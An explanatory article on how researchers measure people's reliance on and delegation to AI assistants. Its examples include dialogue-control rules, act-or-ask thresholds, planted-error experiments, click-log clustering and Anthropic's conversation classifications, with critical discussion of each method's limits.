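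Guo and colleagues need five things to calculate any of this: the facts that determine the payoff, a model of how cases arise, the available actions, the information the person has, and a rule that scores each action. On a quiz, the score is the number of correct answers. For Marta, someone would have to put a price on mistakes. Say the assistant gets 95% of cost calculations right, and checking one takes her an hour that she values at €30. If an error would cost the co-operative €200, checking saves an expected €10, so she should accept the figure. If an error would cost €5,000, checking saves an expected €250, so she should check. If she accepts the figure unchecked, she is overreliant only in the second case, even though the assistant is equally accurate in both.

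The framework also assumes that the person has her own answer before seeing the AI's. Marta never wrote a background section, so there is nothing to compare the assistant's version with. The ideal decision-maker must also choose between the two answers, which is reasonable for yes-or-no questions but too narrow for a conversation, where people combine answers or think of new ones. In the quiz matches that Gor and colleagues studied, the players or at least one of their AI teammates had the right answer 81.2% of the time. Always choosing the best of those answers would have scored no higher, but the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time.

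## How mixed initiative blurs who decided

In a chat, the assistant often proposes the next step and the user only agrees. Yet every delegation rate is based on the assumption that the user decided what to hand over.

1. The assistant supplies a draft and offers to add a comparison with a new gas boiler.
2. Marta had not thought of that. She writes "yes".
3. The assistant adds a comparison over 15 years, at today's gas price.
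4. The log now contains a user message, "yes", and a reply to it. An analyst who counts requests finds one from Marta, and one delegation if she keeps the result.

The log is accurate, but the comparison was the assistant's idea. Nobody discussed the 15-year period either, though it may determine which system looks cheaper.

More detailed logs only partly help. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) notes that existing tracing systems record model calls and agent actions, but not the user's assessment. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a guide to reconstructing what an AI agent did, sorts actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it started itself, and those nobody can classify. None of the four quite fits an action that the agent suggested and the user approved. According to *Let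 the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners care about the difference between what an agent may do and what the user asked for, and the paper recommends that permission systems separate the two. Marta's "yes" gave permission, but it is weaker evidence that she wanted a comparison.

### Rules for who controls a conversation

Researchers were working on this problem long before large language models existed. In 1988, Whittaker and Stenton, in *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues*, analysed four telephone calls in which clients asked an expert about software faults. They sorted utterances into four types and wrote a rule for each, to establish which speaker was directing the conversation:

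- An assertion gives the speaker control, unless it answers a question.
- A command gives the speaker control.
- A question gives the speaker control, unless it responds to the other person's question or command. Such questions usually just clarify what the other person said.
- A prompt, such as "okay" or "uh-huh", gives the listener control, because the speaker has passed up a chance to say something.

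Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, applied the rules to 24 conversations with 1,862 turns. The expert was in control for 60% of turns on a radio show about personal finance and 51% in software support, but for 91% when telling someone how to assemble a water pump. This is roughly what one would expect, since a person seeking advice has to describe the problem, while an apprentice mostly follows instructions. The rules therefore capture a real feature of conversations between people.

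The table applies them to a slightly longer version of Marta's exchange. When a turn contains several utterances, only the last one counts, as in Whittaker and Stenton's analysis.

| What happens | Type | In control |
|---|---|---|
| Marta tells the assistant to draft the section on costs | command | Marta |
| The assistant asks whether it is for residents or the board | question in response to a command | Marta |
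| Marta answers that it is for residents | assertion in answer to a question | assistant |
| The assistant supplies a draft and offers a comparison with gas | question | assistant |
| Marta writes "yes" | assertion in answer to a question | assistant |
| The assistant adds a comparison over 15 years | assertion | assistant |
| Marta writes "okay" | prompt | assistant |

The rules handle the comparison better than the log does, because they assign it to the assistant. But if Marta had written "yes, add it", the rules would have counted her message as a command and given her control, although she would have been agreeing to the same thing. They handle the choice of readers worse than the log does because, taken literally, they give the assistant control at the moment when Marta chooses. They also can't assign the 15 years separately, since each turn has only one controller. And an assistant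 that ended every reply with an offer would seem to control nearly all its own turns, even if the user ignored every offer.

Some of this comes from applying the rules to a task they weren't designed for. The rules track who leads the conversation, and Walker and Whittaker found that changes of control don't always coincide with task boundaries. They also observed that the other person can take control at any point, so whoever has control has it because the other allows it. By that argument, Marta shares responsibility for every step she could have stopped, including ones she never noticed.

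Chu-Carroll and Brown, in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, distinguish two kinds of control. A speaker has the task initiative when proposing what the two should do, and the dialogue initiative when leading the conversation, for example to correct a mistake. In about 27% of 1,042 turns of conversation about planning rail transport, one speaker had the task initiative and the other had the dialogue initiative. The distinction captures what happens when the assistant asks about Marta's readers, because it takes the dialogue initiative while she keeps the task initiative. But when the assistant offers the comparison, it takes both, and the distinction again doesn't account for her approval.

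The task initiative was also harder to identify. Agreement among three coders was 0.69 for the dialogue initiative but only 0.57 for the task initiative, on a scale where 0 is chance and researchers usually want at least 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. Chu-Carroll and Brown object that this statistic is misleading when one category dominates, and one speaker held the task initiative in 96% of turns. The objection is fair, but the reliability of the labels is still unknown.

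*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) presents a newer grid that does allow for shared decisions. Researchers can use it to record whether the human, the AI or both together formed an intention, carried it out, adapted it and set its limits. In the accompanying study, 22 people chatted for a month with a companion chatbot that, unknown to them, had a goal for each conversation. When the researchers revealed its strategies, some participants felt empowered and others felt manipulated. People's accounts of who steered a chat therefore depend partly on what they know about the system's instructions, so asking them may not reliably establish who decided.

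Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, list the meaningful decisions in each and attribute every one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). The distinction is useful, but any overall share would depend on how finely the model divides the work. At those rates, a session with five decisions of each kind gives the user 45% of the total. If the model lists two planning decisions and 18 execution decisions, the user's share is 25%. Each decision is also attributed to one side only, so a proposal that the user approves must count as entirely the user's or entirely Claude's. Anthropic acknowledges that such classifiers are hard to validate, partly because the sessions may be too long and complex for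 human labels to be a reliable standard.

### When an assistant should act, ask or wait

The number of decisions logged as the user's also depends on how readily the assistant asks. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for software that shares the initiative with its user. Among them are that the software should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting and use dialogue to resolve important uncertainties. The paper's example is LookOut, a program that read incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and used that estimate to decide whether to open the calendar, ask first or do nothing.

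The choice between acting and waiting depends on that probability, p, and on four utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the user on a scale from 0 to 1:

value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

value of waiting = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold above which the program should act:

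threshold = cost of intruding ÷ (cost of intruding + benefit of helping)

The cost of intruding is u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted), and the benefit of helping is u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). Suppose these are the utilities for Marta's comparison with gas:

| | She wants it | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Add it | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the assistant can't ask, an unwanted comparison loses 0.9 and a wanted one gains 0.6, so it should add the comparison when p, the probability that she wants it, is above 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or 60%. Asking is nearly as good as acting when she wants the comparison and much less annoying when she doesn't, so allowing it replaces the single threshold with two. The assistant should wait when p is below about 29%, ask when it is between 29% and 87.5%, and add the comparison without asking when it is above 87.5%.

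At a probability of 60%, then, the assistant asks, Marta says yes, and the log shows a user request. Now suppose the product gets a button for removing an unwanted passage, which raises the utility of an unwanted comparison from 0.1 to 0.7. The threshold between asking and acting falls to 50%, so the assistant adds the comparison without asking, and the log shows no request. Marta's wishes are the same in both cases. A researcher comparing the two versions might conclude that users had become more passive, when only the assistant's behaviour had changed.

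LookOut let users set the utilities or thresholds, which is arguably delegation too, like choosing a permission setting in Claude Code. It also accepted "yes", "sure" and "do it" as equivalent answers, which makes sense for a calendar program. But under Whittaker and Stenton's rules, "do it" is a command and would put the user in control, while "yes" would not.

Horvitz's model also assumes that the user either already has the goal or does not. That assumption suits a meeting someone has just proposed by email. Marta had no view about a gas comparison until the assistant offered one, so the model's probability could only describe how likely she was to agree. If an assistant is good at predicting agreement, its users may say yes to many things they would never have asked for.

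### What happens after people answer a question

Assistants increasingly ask about preferences before they answer, and developers are training models to ask more. On difficult tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A question should make the user's part in a decision clearer, because she states what she wants, but it also changes how she treats the assistant's answer.

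In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, from a set of six that included buying earbuds and renting a flat. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For a smart lock, installation had to happen within a week, but participants could prefer to install it themselves or have someone else do it. Half the participants received a recommendation of about 200 words straight away. The other half first answered questions about their preferences on two of the three parts, and the recommendation followed their answers.

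The researchers prepared the recommendations in advance, with one paragraph for each part. Every participant saw one correct recommendation and two that each broke a single requirement, for example by giving a two-week delivery time for the lock. This produced 540 observations, 360 of them with an error. In the group that answered questions, one error was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't. The requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone could find the errors by comparing the recommendation with them.

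Participants then either accepted the whole response or marked any paragraph they wanted changed and wrote a request. The table covers only responses with an error.

| | No questions | Questions | Error in a part asked about | Error in the other part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole response | 39% | 52% | 60% | 43% |
| Kept the paragraph with the error | 57% | 66% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the error in a request | 38% | 30% | 23% | 37% |

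The two ways of counting acceptance lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. Questions significantly raised acceptance of faulty advice when it was counted by response (p = 0.034), but the nine-point increase by paragraph could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Without questions, people kept the faulty paragraph in 57% of cases but accepted the whole response in only 39%. In the 18% of cases that make up the difference, they left the error in place and asked for a change somewhere else. Those cases would count as healthy scepticism by response but as overreliance by paragraph.

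Questions seem to have made people more willing to accept responses in general, without much effect on their ability to tell good ones from bad ones. People in the group with questions accepted more faulty responses, but also more correct ones (76% against 61%). Acceptance rates for correct and faulty responses differed by 24 points with questions and 22 without. They also spent less time on the response before opening the evaluation page, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 in the other group, and the difference was similar when the response contained no error. They reported less need to double-check, though not more trust in the assistant. Fewer of them named the error or later said they had noticed it, but neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

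The evidence for less critical reading is stronger within the group that answered questions. Its members named 23% of the errors in the parts they had been asked about and 37% of those in the other part (p = 0.019). The group without questions named almost the same share as the latter, which suggests that users read less critically mainly where the assistant had asked questions. Zheng and colleagues propose that a completed exchange about one part of the task makes that part feel settled. If a user says she wants to install the lock herself and the assistant's answer respects this, she may not check the delivery date.

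The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting what one asked for. Paragraphs on the parts participants were asked about followed their preferences, while all other paragraphs followed a preference chosen at random. People may have checked a recommendation less carefully because it suited them, and some of the extra acceptance was surely deserved. Failing to notice errors also didn't explain every accepted one. Participants kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the problem, although these recollections may be unreliable because the researchers had already explained the error. The decisions were also fictional, and people might check more carefully before buying a real lock.

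Still, the result complicates the idea that an assistant returns a decision to the user by asking a question. The participants chose between the options, but the assistant chose which parts to ask about, and this apparently affected which errors got through.

### Requirements that the user sets in advance

One can specify in advance what the AI must not do to the user's own judgement, instead of working out afterwards who decided what. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems with a list of possible answers, such as diagnoses. In each round, the user names a few candidates and the AI responds with its own set, and both can add free text. The user decides when to stop, and then both learn the right answer.

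The framework has two requirements, which are simplest when there is only one round:

- Counterfactual harm occurs when the person's candidates include the right answer and the AI's do not. It should happen in at most a share ε of the cases where the person had the right answer.
- Complementarity means that the AI's candidates include the right answer when the person's do not. It should fail in at most a share δ of the cases where the person had missed the answer.

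When a collaboration has several rounds, "the person had the right answer" is ambiguous. It could mean that she has it now, that she has named it in two consecutive rounds, or that she named it at any point. Noorani and colleagues let the user choose by supplying one rule for harm and another for complementarity. Under each rule, a problem counts as one error if there is at least one round in which the rule applies and the AI omits the right answer.

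The AI gives each candidate a score of 1 minus its estimated probability, and includes the candidate if the score is below a threshold. In the simplest version, there is one threshold for candidates the person has named and another for the rest. After each problem, both thresholds change:

new threshold = old threshold + step size × (error − allowed rate)

The error is 1 or 0, and a threshold never falls below zero. With an allowed error rate of 5% and a step size of 0.05, an error raises a threshold of 0.50 to 0.5475, so the AI lists more candidates next time. A problem without an error lowers it from 0.50 to 0.4975. Nineteen such problems cancel out one error, so the procedure steers the error rate towards one in twenty.

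Noorani and colleagues prove that after T problems, the average error rate is at most

allowed rate + (1 + step size) ÷ (step size × T)

whatever the person does and however good the model is. With the numbers above, the limit is 7.1% after 1,000 problems. After 20 problems it is 110%, which is no guarantee at all. A larger step size gives a tighter limit, but a single error then makes the AI list far more candidates. The guarantee also puts no limit on the length of the list. An AI that named every possible diagnosis would satisfy both requirements and help nobody.

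The two versions also use different denominators. The one-round version measures harm as a share of the cases in which the person had the right answer, while the guarantee for several rounds limits harm as a share of all problems. If a person has the right answer in only a fifth of problems, an allowed rate of 5% overall permits harm in a quarter of the cases where the person was right.

In a simulated medical test, one language model played the person and another the AI, each with part of a patient's information. In a second test, 50 people saw a cluttered picture for one second and estimated how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving a range of three numbers. They then saw an AI's suggestions, looked again for half a second and revised their range. After another reply from the AI, they gave a final answer. Each person used one of three versions, chosen at random. The error rates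 settled near their targets in both tests.

With one of the two versions that allowed 5% harm, people who started with the right number abandoned it in 35.3% of trials with a harm error and 5.1% of the others. Hard pictures could explain part of that gap, since they would make both the AI and the person more likely to make mistakes. Random assignment makes the comparison between versions better evidence. People abandoned correct answers more often when the AI was allowed more harm, and recovered from mistakes more often under the stricter complementarity target.

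Users of this framework must therefore supply the two rules and the two allowed rates before they start, and the task must have a fixed set of answers and a correct answer that eventually becomes known. The problem of choosing units then becomes one of choosing a rule. Suppose the right number of shapes is 12. Someone guesses 11 to 13 in the first round and 14 to 16 in the next two, and the AI includes 12 only in the first round. The AI has made a harm error if the rule requires only that she had the right answer at some point, but not if she must have it now. Either way, the whole problem counts once, even if the AI omits the answer in several rounds.

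An explicit rule is still an improvement because readers can see it and try another. But Marta's report has no list of possible answers, and Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended outputs may need a different approach. The rules also depend only on which candidates the person names, not on where she got them. If the AI suggests 12, the person adopts it in the next round, and the AI then drops it, the framework records harm to her judgement even though 12 came from the AI.

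## Measuring reliance from transcripts and behaviour logs

Few conversations come with a list of possible answers or with rules the user set beforehand, so a researcher usually has to infer reliance from a transcript, the finished work and perhaps a log of clicks and keystrokes.

In a paper first posted in 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues argue that older measures of reliance fail in conversation because it lacks the discrete decision points they need. In a judge-advisor experiment, the person receives advice and then accepts or rejects it. A user who asks, rewords and revises over many turns has no such moment, and the assistant may shape how she frames a problem without recommending anything. Even an explicit recommendation can be hard to score. If a user accepts the assistant's argument for one of two options but then picks the other, this counts as no reliance under the agreement fraction,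 although some of her reasoning came from the assistant.

As replacements, Ibrahim and colleagues propose following adoption through the session, scoring the influence of each turn, comparing texts by edit distance and similarity, judging the outcome, and planting errors in the AI's replies. They mostly name these measures without explaining how to calculate them, and the difficulties appear when someone tries to apply them.

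### Following adoption through a session

Marta's report for the residents took eight turns. In the five where the assistant drafted new sentences, she kept 100%, 0%, 80%, 0% and 40% of them. She rejected the first costs section because it left out a grant, so the 0% for that turn reflects the draft more than her opinion of the assistant. Someone who saw only the percentages might think that her trust collapsed twice and partly recovered.

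A count by turn can also credit the wrong reply. If the eight cost sentences Marta kept in turn 5 were already in the turn 4 draft, turn 4 scores zero for text that ended up in the report. A fair influence score would have to trace every sentence back to the turn where it first appeared. Ideas are harder to trace than sentences. Ibrahim and colleagues hope that tracking across turns will reveal whether early suggestions anchor later decisions, but a log can't show what Marta would have written without the ideas in turn 1.

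### What edit distance misses

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Dividing by length gives a score from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones:

normalised edit distance = number of edits ÷ number of words in the longer text

Suppose the assistant writes, "The work should start in May, after the heating season ends." Marta could respond in two ways:

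| Marta's sentence | Edits | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| "The work should start in March, before the heating season ends." | 2 words replaced | 2/11 = 0.18 |
| "Let's wait until nobody needs radiators before we begin." | 9 words replaced, 2 deleted | 11/11 = 1 |

As with the earlier sentences about heating costs, the scores are the reverse of what they should be, because Marta rejects the advice in the March sentence and adopts it in the radiator one.

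Semantic similarity scores should handle rewording better. A model turns each passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and the score measures how close two lists are. The score would probably detect the resemblance between the radiator sentence and the assistant's. It would probably also rate the March sentence as very close, because such scores depend heavily on subject matter and shared vocabulary.

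Ibrahim and colleagues suggest scoring sentences and paragraphs separately. If Marta copied half the sections of a report and wrote the rest herself, it can have the same overall distance as a report she reworded evenly throughout. Separate scores help distinguish the two.

Finer detail doesn't reveal who wrote the words first, though. When the assistant corrects Marta's spelling, its output is almost identical to the final report because nearly all of that text was already there. One remedy is to compare both with an earlier draft, which plays the part of the first answer in a judge-advisor experiment:

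shift towards the AI = distance between first draft and AI text − distance between final text and AI text

For the spelling correction, both distances and the shift are close to zero. But Marta never drafted the background section herself, and many people ask for a text because they don't have a draft.

### Judging by what came of it

For work without a correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by the outcome. Relying on the AI counts as appropriate if the user gets the desired outcome and as overreliance if she does not. She underrelies if she fails without the AI when relying on it alone would have succeeded.

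These definitions make it possible to study advice about careers or relationships, but they make the classification of reliance depend partly on luck and other people's decisions. If Marta uses a wrong running-cost figure and the board still picks a system that suits the building, her reliance counts as appropriate. She counts as overrelying if the figure is right but the board chooses poorly. This is hard to reconcile with the definition the same paper adopts elsewhere, where overreliance means accepting a wrong output or delegating when one shouldn't. Underreliance is even harder to establish, because the researcher has to know what would have happened if the user had left everything to the AI.

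Judgements about reliance also depend on when the researcher measures it. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring factual tasks immediately and advice or plans after days or weeks. Even a few weeks is too soon to judge advice about a heat pump.

### Planted errors and a log of every click

When researchers plant errors in a conversation, they know in advance which claims are wrong and can count how many remain in the user's work, even if the conversation is long. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined planted errors with a detailed log of users' behaviour to find out what people do when they overrely.

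They recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22. Participants had the task on one half of the screen and a chatbot based on GPT-4 on the other, along with a search engine. There were three tasks, with a limit of 15 minutes for each attempt:

- In the quiz, people ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for survival on the moon or in a desert, both with and without the chatbot. The chatbot recommended a wrong ranking.
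- In the summary task, they condensed a 700-word scientific article. The researchers planted 11 errors, such as a claim that sneezing flushes out cells, where the article had "particulates".
- In the planning task, they prepared a trip to Copenhagen. The 20 planted errors included false admission prices and sights that were not in the city.

Liu and colleagues had also instructed the chatbot to stand by its errors if anyone questioned them.

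For the summary and the trip, a participant's overreliance score was the share of planted errors that survived in the final text. For the quiz, the researchers compared how far each person's rankings were from the experts' with and without the chatbot, and rescaled the differences:

score = (person's change − smallest change) ÷ (largest change − smallest change)

A positive change means a worse ranking with the chatbot. If the changes range from −20 to +60, someone who did equally well with or without the chatbot scores 20/80, or 0.25, despite having suffered no harm. The quiz score therefore shows only where a person stands among the other participants. A writer can get a low summary score without noticing any errors, simply by leaving out the passages that contain them. None of the three scores counts correct information that people failed to use, so they measure overreliance but not underreliance.

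### From keystrokes to five patterns

A browser extension recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, deleting, copying and pasting, as well as pauses of more than three seconds. Liu and colleagues wanted to find recurring sequences in this log without deciding beforehand what to look for. Their method had five steps:

1. They cut each person's log into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second.
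2. They described each action in a window by 37 numbers, which recorded what the person did, when, on which page, and details such as the length of a copied text.
3. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. The compressed version summarises a whole window, and windows with similar sequences should end up close together. Each combination of task and window length had its own network, which made 18 in total.
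4. They ran a clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, which finds regions where many windows lie close together and treats isolated ones as noise. The overreliance scores played no part in this step.
5. They gave every window its owner's overreliance score for the whole task and compared the scores across clusters. To pass, a cluster needed similar scores in the data used to build it and in separate test data, and the average in one had to predict the average in the other.

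This produced 154 clusters, of which 54 passed. In 18 of those, overreliance was significantly high or low. The researchers then manually interpreted the 20 windows nearest the centre of each selected cluster, with help from what participants had written about their strategies, and identified five patterns.

| Pattern | Task | With high overreliance | With low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | trip | 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | 1–3 times a minute, sometimes with editing |
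| Reading the task first | summary, trip | not found | scrolling and pausing on the task page near the start |
| Returning to the AI's reply | quiz | a look at the reply before each ranking | one look, then several rankings in a row |
| Finding a place to edit | summary | rapid scrolling, then one long copy or paste | careful placing of the cursor, then small edits |
| Pausing before a prompt | quiz | a long pause, then typing and deleting a question | not found |

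The link between pasting and overreliance comes partly from the scoring. If the chatbot's paragraphs contain planted errors, someone who pastes more of them will usually hand in more errors. With an accurate chatbot, the same pasting would have quickly produced a good itinerary. Reading the task first is more informative, because it doesn't directly change the number of errors in the text.

The pausing pattern is the most surprising, although it covers only nine participants. They seem to have had doubts and acted on them. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until it "convinced me". In Biswas and Lin's study of public conversations, messages like these would count as scrutiny, but here they were associated with high overreliance. The study's design probably explains much of this, because the chatbot was instructed to defend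 its errors. With an assistant that admits mistakes, the same questions might have led people to the right answer.

The evidence is statistically weaker than the number of windows suggests. A 15-minute task yields up to 841 one-minute windows per person, but neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 seconds, and all the windows come from only 77 people. Each person has one score per task, so a minute of careful work early on gets a high overreliance score if the person pasted everything later. The test for similar scores is also lenient. Liu and colleagues accepted a cluster when its two sets of scores did not differ significantly, which can happen because a set is small.

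The patterns also don't show why people behaved as they did. Liu and colleagues point out that time pressure, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same clicks. They interpret fast pasting as intuitive thinking and careful editing as deliberate thinking, but had no independent measure of people's thinking.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that software could use the patterns as soft triggers for help, such as highlighting names and numbers in pasted text. Suppose a quarter of users are overrelying, and a pattern appears in 60% of them and 20% of everyone else. Among 100 users, it flags 15 who are overrelying and 15 who aren't, so half of the warnings go to the wrong people. That may be acceptable when the software only highlights a number, but it is harder to defend when the software restricts how far a user can scroll, which they also suggest. They say they had too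 little data to build a predictive model.

### Asking for the move or thinking aloud

Some drawbacks of reliance appear only when people work without the AI. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compared how people talked to an assistant with how well they later did alone. In the first experiment, 139 people worked on a puzzle from the end of a Connect Four game with help from GPT-5.5, then a similar puzzle without help. In the second, 111 people worked on one Othello puzzle with the same kind of help and then two alone, while another 100 worked on all three without AI. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time and allowed it to reveal the move on request.

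To code the conversations, they sorted messages by dialogue act, meaning what a message does in the conversation. "What should I do now?" is a solution request. A player who explains that a certain square would let the opponent block a diagonal is thinking aloud. Three language models labelled every message, the majority decided, and a message could have several labels. Each participant then received a score for each act:

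prevalence = messages containing the act ÷ all the participant's messages

On 150 messages, chance-corrected agreement with a human coder was 0.94 for solution requests but only 0.62 for thinking aloud.

The table gives the rank correlations between prevalence and the number of discs that Othello players held at the end.

| | With the assistant | Alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Solution requests | +0.38 | −0.22 |
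| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |

All but the −0.05 are statistically significant. The two correlations with later play are small to moderate. Thinking aloud accounts for about 13% of the variation in players' ranks (0.36²) and solution requests for about 5%. These findings partly overlap, because people seldom did both in one message, so a player with more of one usually had less of the other. In Connect Four, a one-standard-deviation increase in thinking aloud was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of a higher score when playing alone, after adjusting for earlier performance, AI use and initial skill.

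Othello players who did well with the assistant were less likely to do well alone than those who did badly with it. Li and colleagues classified 29 of the 97 players who finished every round as doing well with help, and 11 of those (38%) as also doing well alone. Of the 68 who did badly with help, 45 (66%) did well alone. Measuring outcomes at the end of the conversation would therefore have tended to favour the players who went on to do worse.

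A measure of correctness would not have detected the problem either, because players could ask for the best move. A player who always asked for it and played it wasn't accepting wrong output. Whether she was overreliant depends on what she wanted from the game. If she wanted to learn Othello, she was arguably overreliant in the other sense, because she delegated where delegation was undesirable.

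The assistant did not harm later play on average. People with the assistant finished the assisted round with 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without AI. When they later played alone, they held 0.25 more discs than the group without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Players who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages held 1.78 more, but this compares a self-selected part of one group with the whole of the other. Attentive players may both explain their reasoning and learn more from a game. Li and colleagues claim only an association. It remained after they adjusted for three measures of skill from before the assistant became available, but they acknowledge that those measures barely predicted performance even without AI, so the adjustment proves little.

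The thinking-aloud label covers different behaviour, since some players were working through the position while others were indirectly asking for the move. Li and colleagues clustered 139 of the thinking-aloud messages by the replies they tended to receive. In one cluster, players named a move and asked whether it worked, as in "I'm considering G2. Does this work?" The odds that the assistant simply gave the answer were 6.7 times as high for these messages as for other thinking-aloud messages.

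### Scoring the assistant's side

In both experiments the assistant's conduct mattered, whether it defended an error or gave away a move. Ding and Tan (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction*, propose that evaluators score this conduct directly, on three qualities:

- Transparency is whether the assistant explains its reasoning clearly, for example with steps or sources.
- Consistency is whether its behaviour stays stable across similar conditions, such as repeated runs or paraphrased prompts.
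- Refinement is whether it supports revision over several turns and responds to feedback.

For each quality, Ding and Tan give evaluators questions to ask, such as whether the revisions stay in line with the user's goals. Their one worked example is a conversation about code that plays no sound. When the user says she doesn't understand how to fix it, one model repeats a general point about variables, and the other tells her which two names to compare. Ding and Tan argue that a judge assessing only correctness might rate both models highly.

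The proposal is a workshop position paper and has not been validated empirically. It has no trained raters, no data on rater agreement, and no evidence that better scores go with better results for users. An earlier review of 126 sources informed the proposal, which supports its choice of themes but doesn't show that they can be measured reliably.

The three qualities are also weak evidence that a chatbot's claims are true. The chatbot in Liu and colleagues' experiment made the same wrong claims whenever people asked, and it gave plausible reasons for them, so it might have scored well on consistency and even on transparency. Consistency also requires comparing runs, so an evaluator can't score it fully from a single transcript.

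### One label for a whole conversation

Companies have far more conversations than anyone could read, so they use models to classify them. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, assigns each conversation to one of five types of interaction and combines the types into two groups.

| Type | What happens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | automation |
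| Feedback loop | Claude does the task and the user sends it back with a comment | automation |
| Task iteration | the user and Claude refine something together | augmentation |
| Validation | the user asks for feedback | augmentation |
| Learning | the user asks for an explanation | augmentation |

In its *Economic primitives* report, Anthropic (2026) classified 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation. Directive conversations made up 32%, down from 39% in August but up from 27% in January 2025. In the *Learning curves* report, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly further by February 2026. These changes don't necessarily mean that individual users changed their habits, because the mix of uses also shifted. Between November and February, for example, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from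 35% to 42%.

A classifier that gives each conversation a single label would probably call Marta's eight-turn session task iteration, which counts as augmentation, because she sent back two sections. That label would not record that she pasted in the background section whole and never reread the spelling correction. If she had opened a new chat for each part of the work, there would have been six conversations, two of them directive, and the automation share would have been 33% instead of 0% for the same work.

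The groups are also hard to tell apart. In the June 2026 report on the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) illustrates a feedback loop with a user who asks for an edited email and then asks for a more casual version. *Economic primitives* associates task iteration with words such as "edit", "rewrite" and "revise". An editing session could plausibly fit either category, and the category chosen determines whether it counts as automation.

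The label also doesn't record what the user did with the result. A user may give a directive and discard the answer, or ask for an explanation and base a large decision on it without checking it. The categories describe how users ask, which is only loosely related to whether they delegate, in the sense of accepting the AI's result.

The June report identifies the main product of each conversation, such as a document or a piece of code, and rates how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. For blog posts and articles, the median conversation in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the difference in autonomy to people delegating more of the same tasks in Claude Code. But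 these are still averages over whole sessions. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also gave each session a single category, one of 20 kinds of work, in a separate analysis of 1.2 million Cowork sessions.

When software uses Claude through its API, the unit of analysis can be smaller than a session. Claude Code splits one job into many calls to the model, and Anthropic notes that its classifier labels these calls as distinct tasks. An afternoon of programming can therefore produce many more observations than a long chat, which counts as one.

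Such differences can reverse a conclusion about whether experience makes people delegate more. On Claude.ai, people who had signed up at least six months earlier used directive conversations less than newer users did. But Anthropic's earlier figures showed that experienced Claude Code users were more likely to let the agent run without approvals.

Transcripts also don't show what people retain. Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions and found that people with more automated use reported learning from AI about as often as others did. It adds that these are self-assessments, so skills could still erode. Li and colleagues' results support that caution. After playing rounds alone, Othello players who had earlier used the assistant rated their own success higher than the group without AI did (2.95 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale), although they had not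 played detectably better.

### Choosing a measure

| Approach | Unit | Data needed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption by turn | turn | transcript and finished work | when AI text entered the work |
| Edit distance and similarity | sentence, paragraph or document | AI text, final text and ideally an earlier draft | how much wording or subject matter they share |
| Outcome | session, or a longer period | results, sometimes weeks later | whether the user reached the goal |
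| Planted errors | error | replies that the researcher controls | which falsehoods people passed on |
| Patterns of clicks | window of seconds | detailed log and a separate overreliance score | behaviour that goes with overreliance |
| Dialogue acts | message | transcript and a later test | ways of asking that go with later performance |
| Transparency, consistency and refinement | one or more conversations | transcripts and repeated runs | qualities of the assistant |
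| Conversation labels | conversation | many transcripts | broad trends in use |

The approaches that scale best give the least information about whether reliance was justified. A company can label a million conversations, but it seldom knows which replies were wrong or what happened to them afterwards. Researchers who plant errors know which claims are wrong, but their method requires an artificial task and an assistant that misleads people on purpose, which a company could hardly do to its customers.

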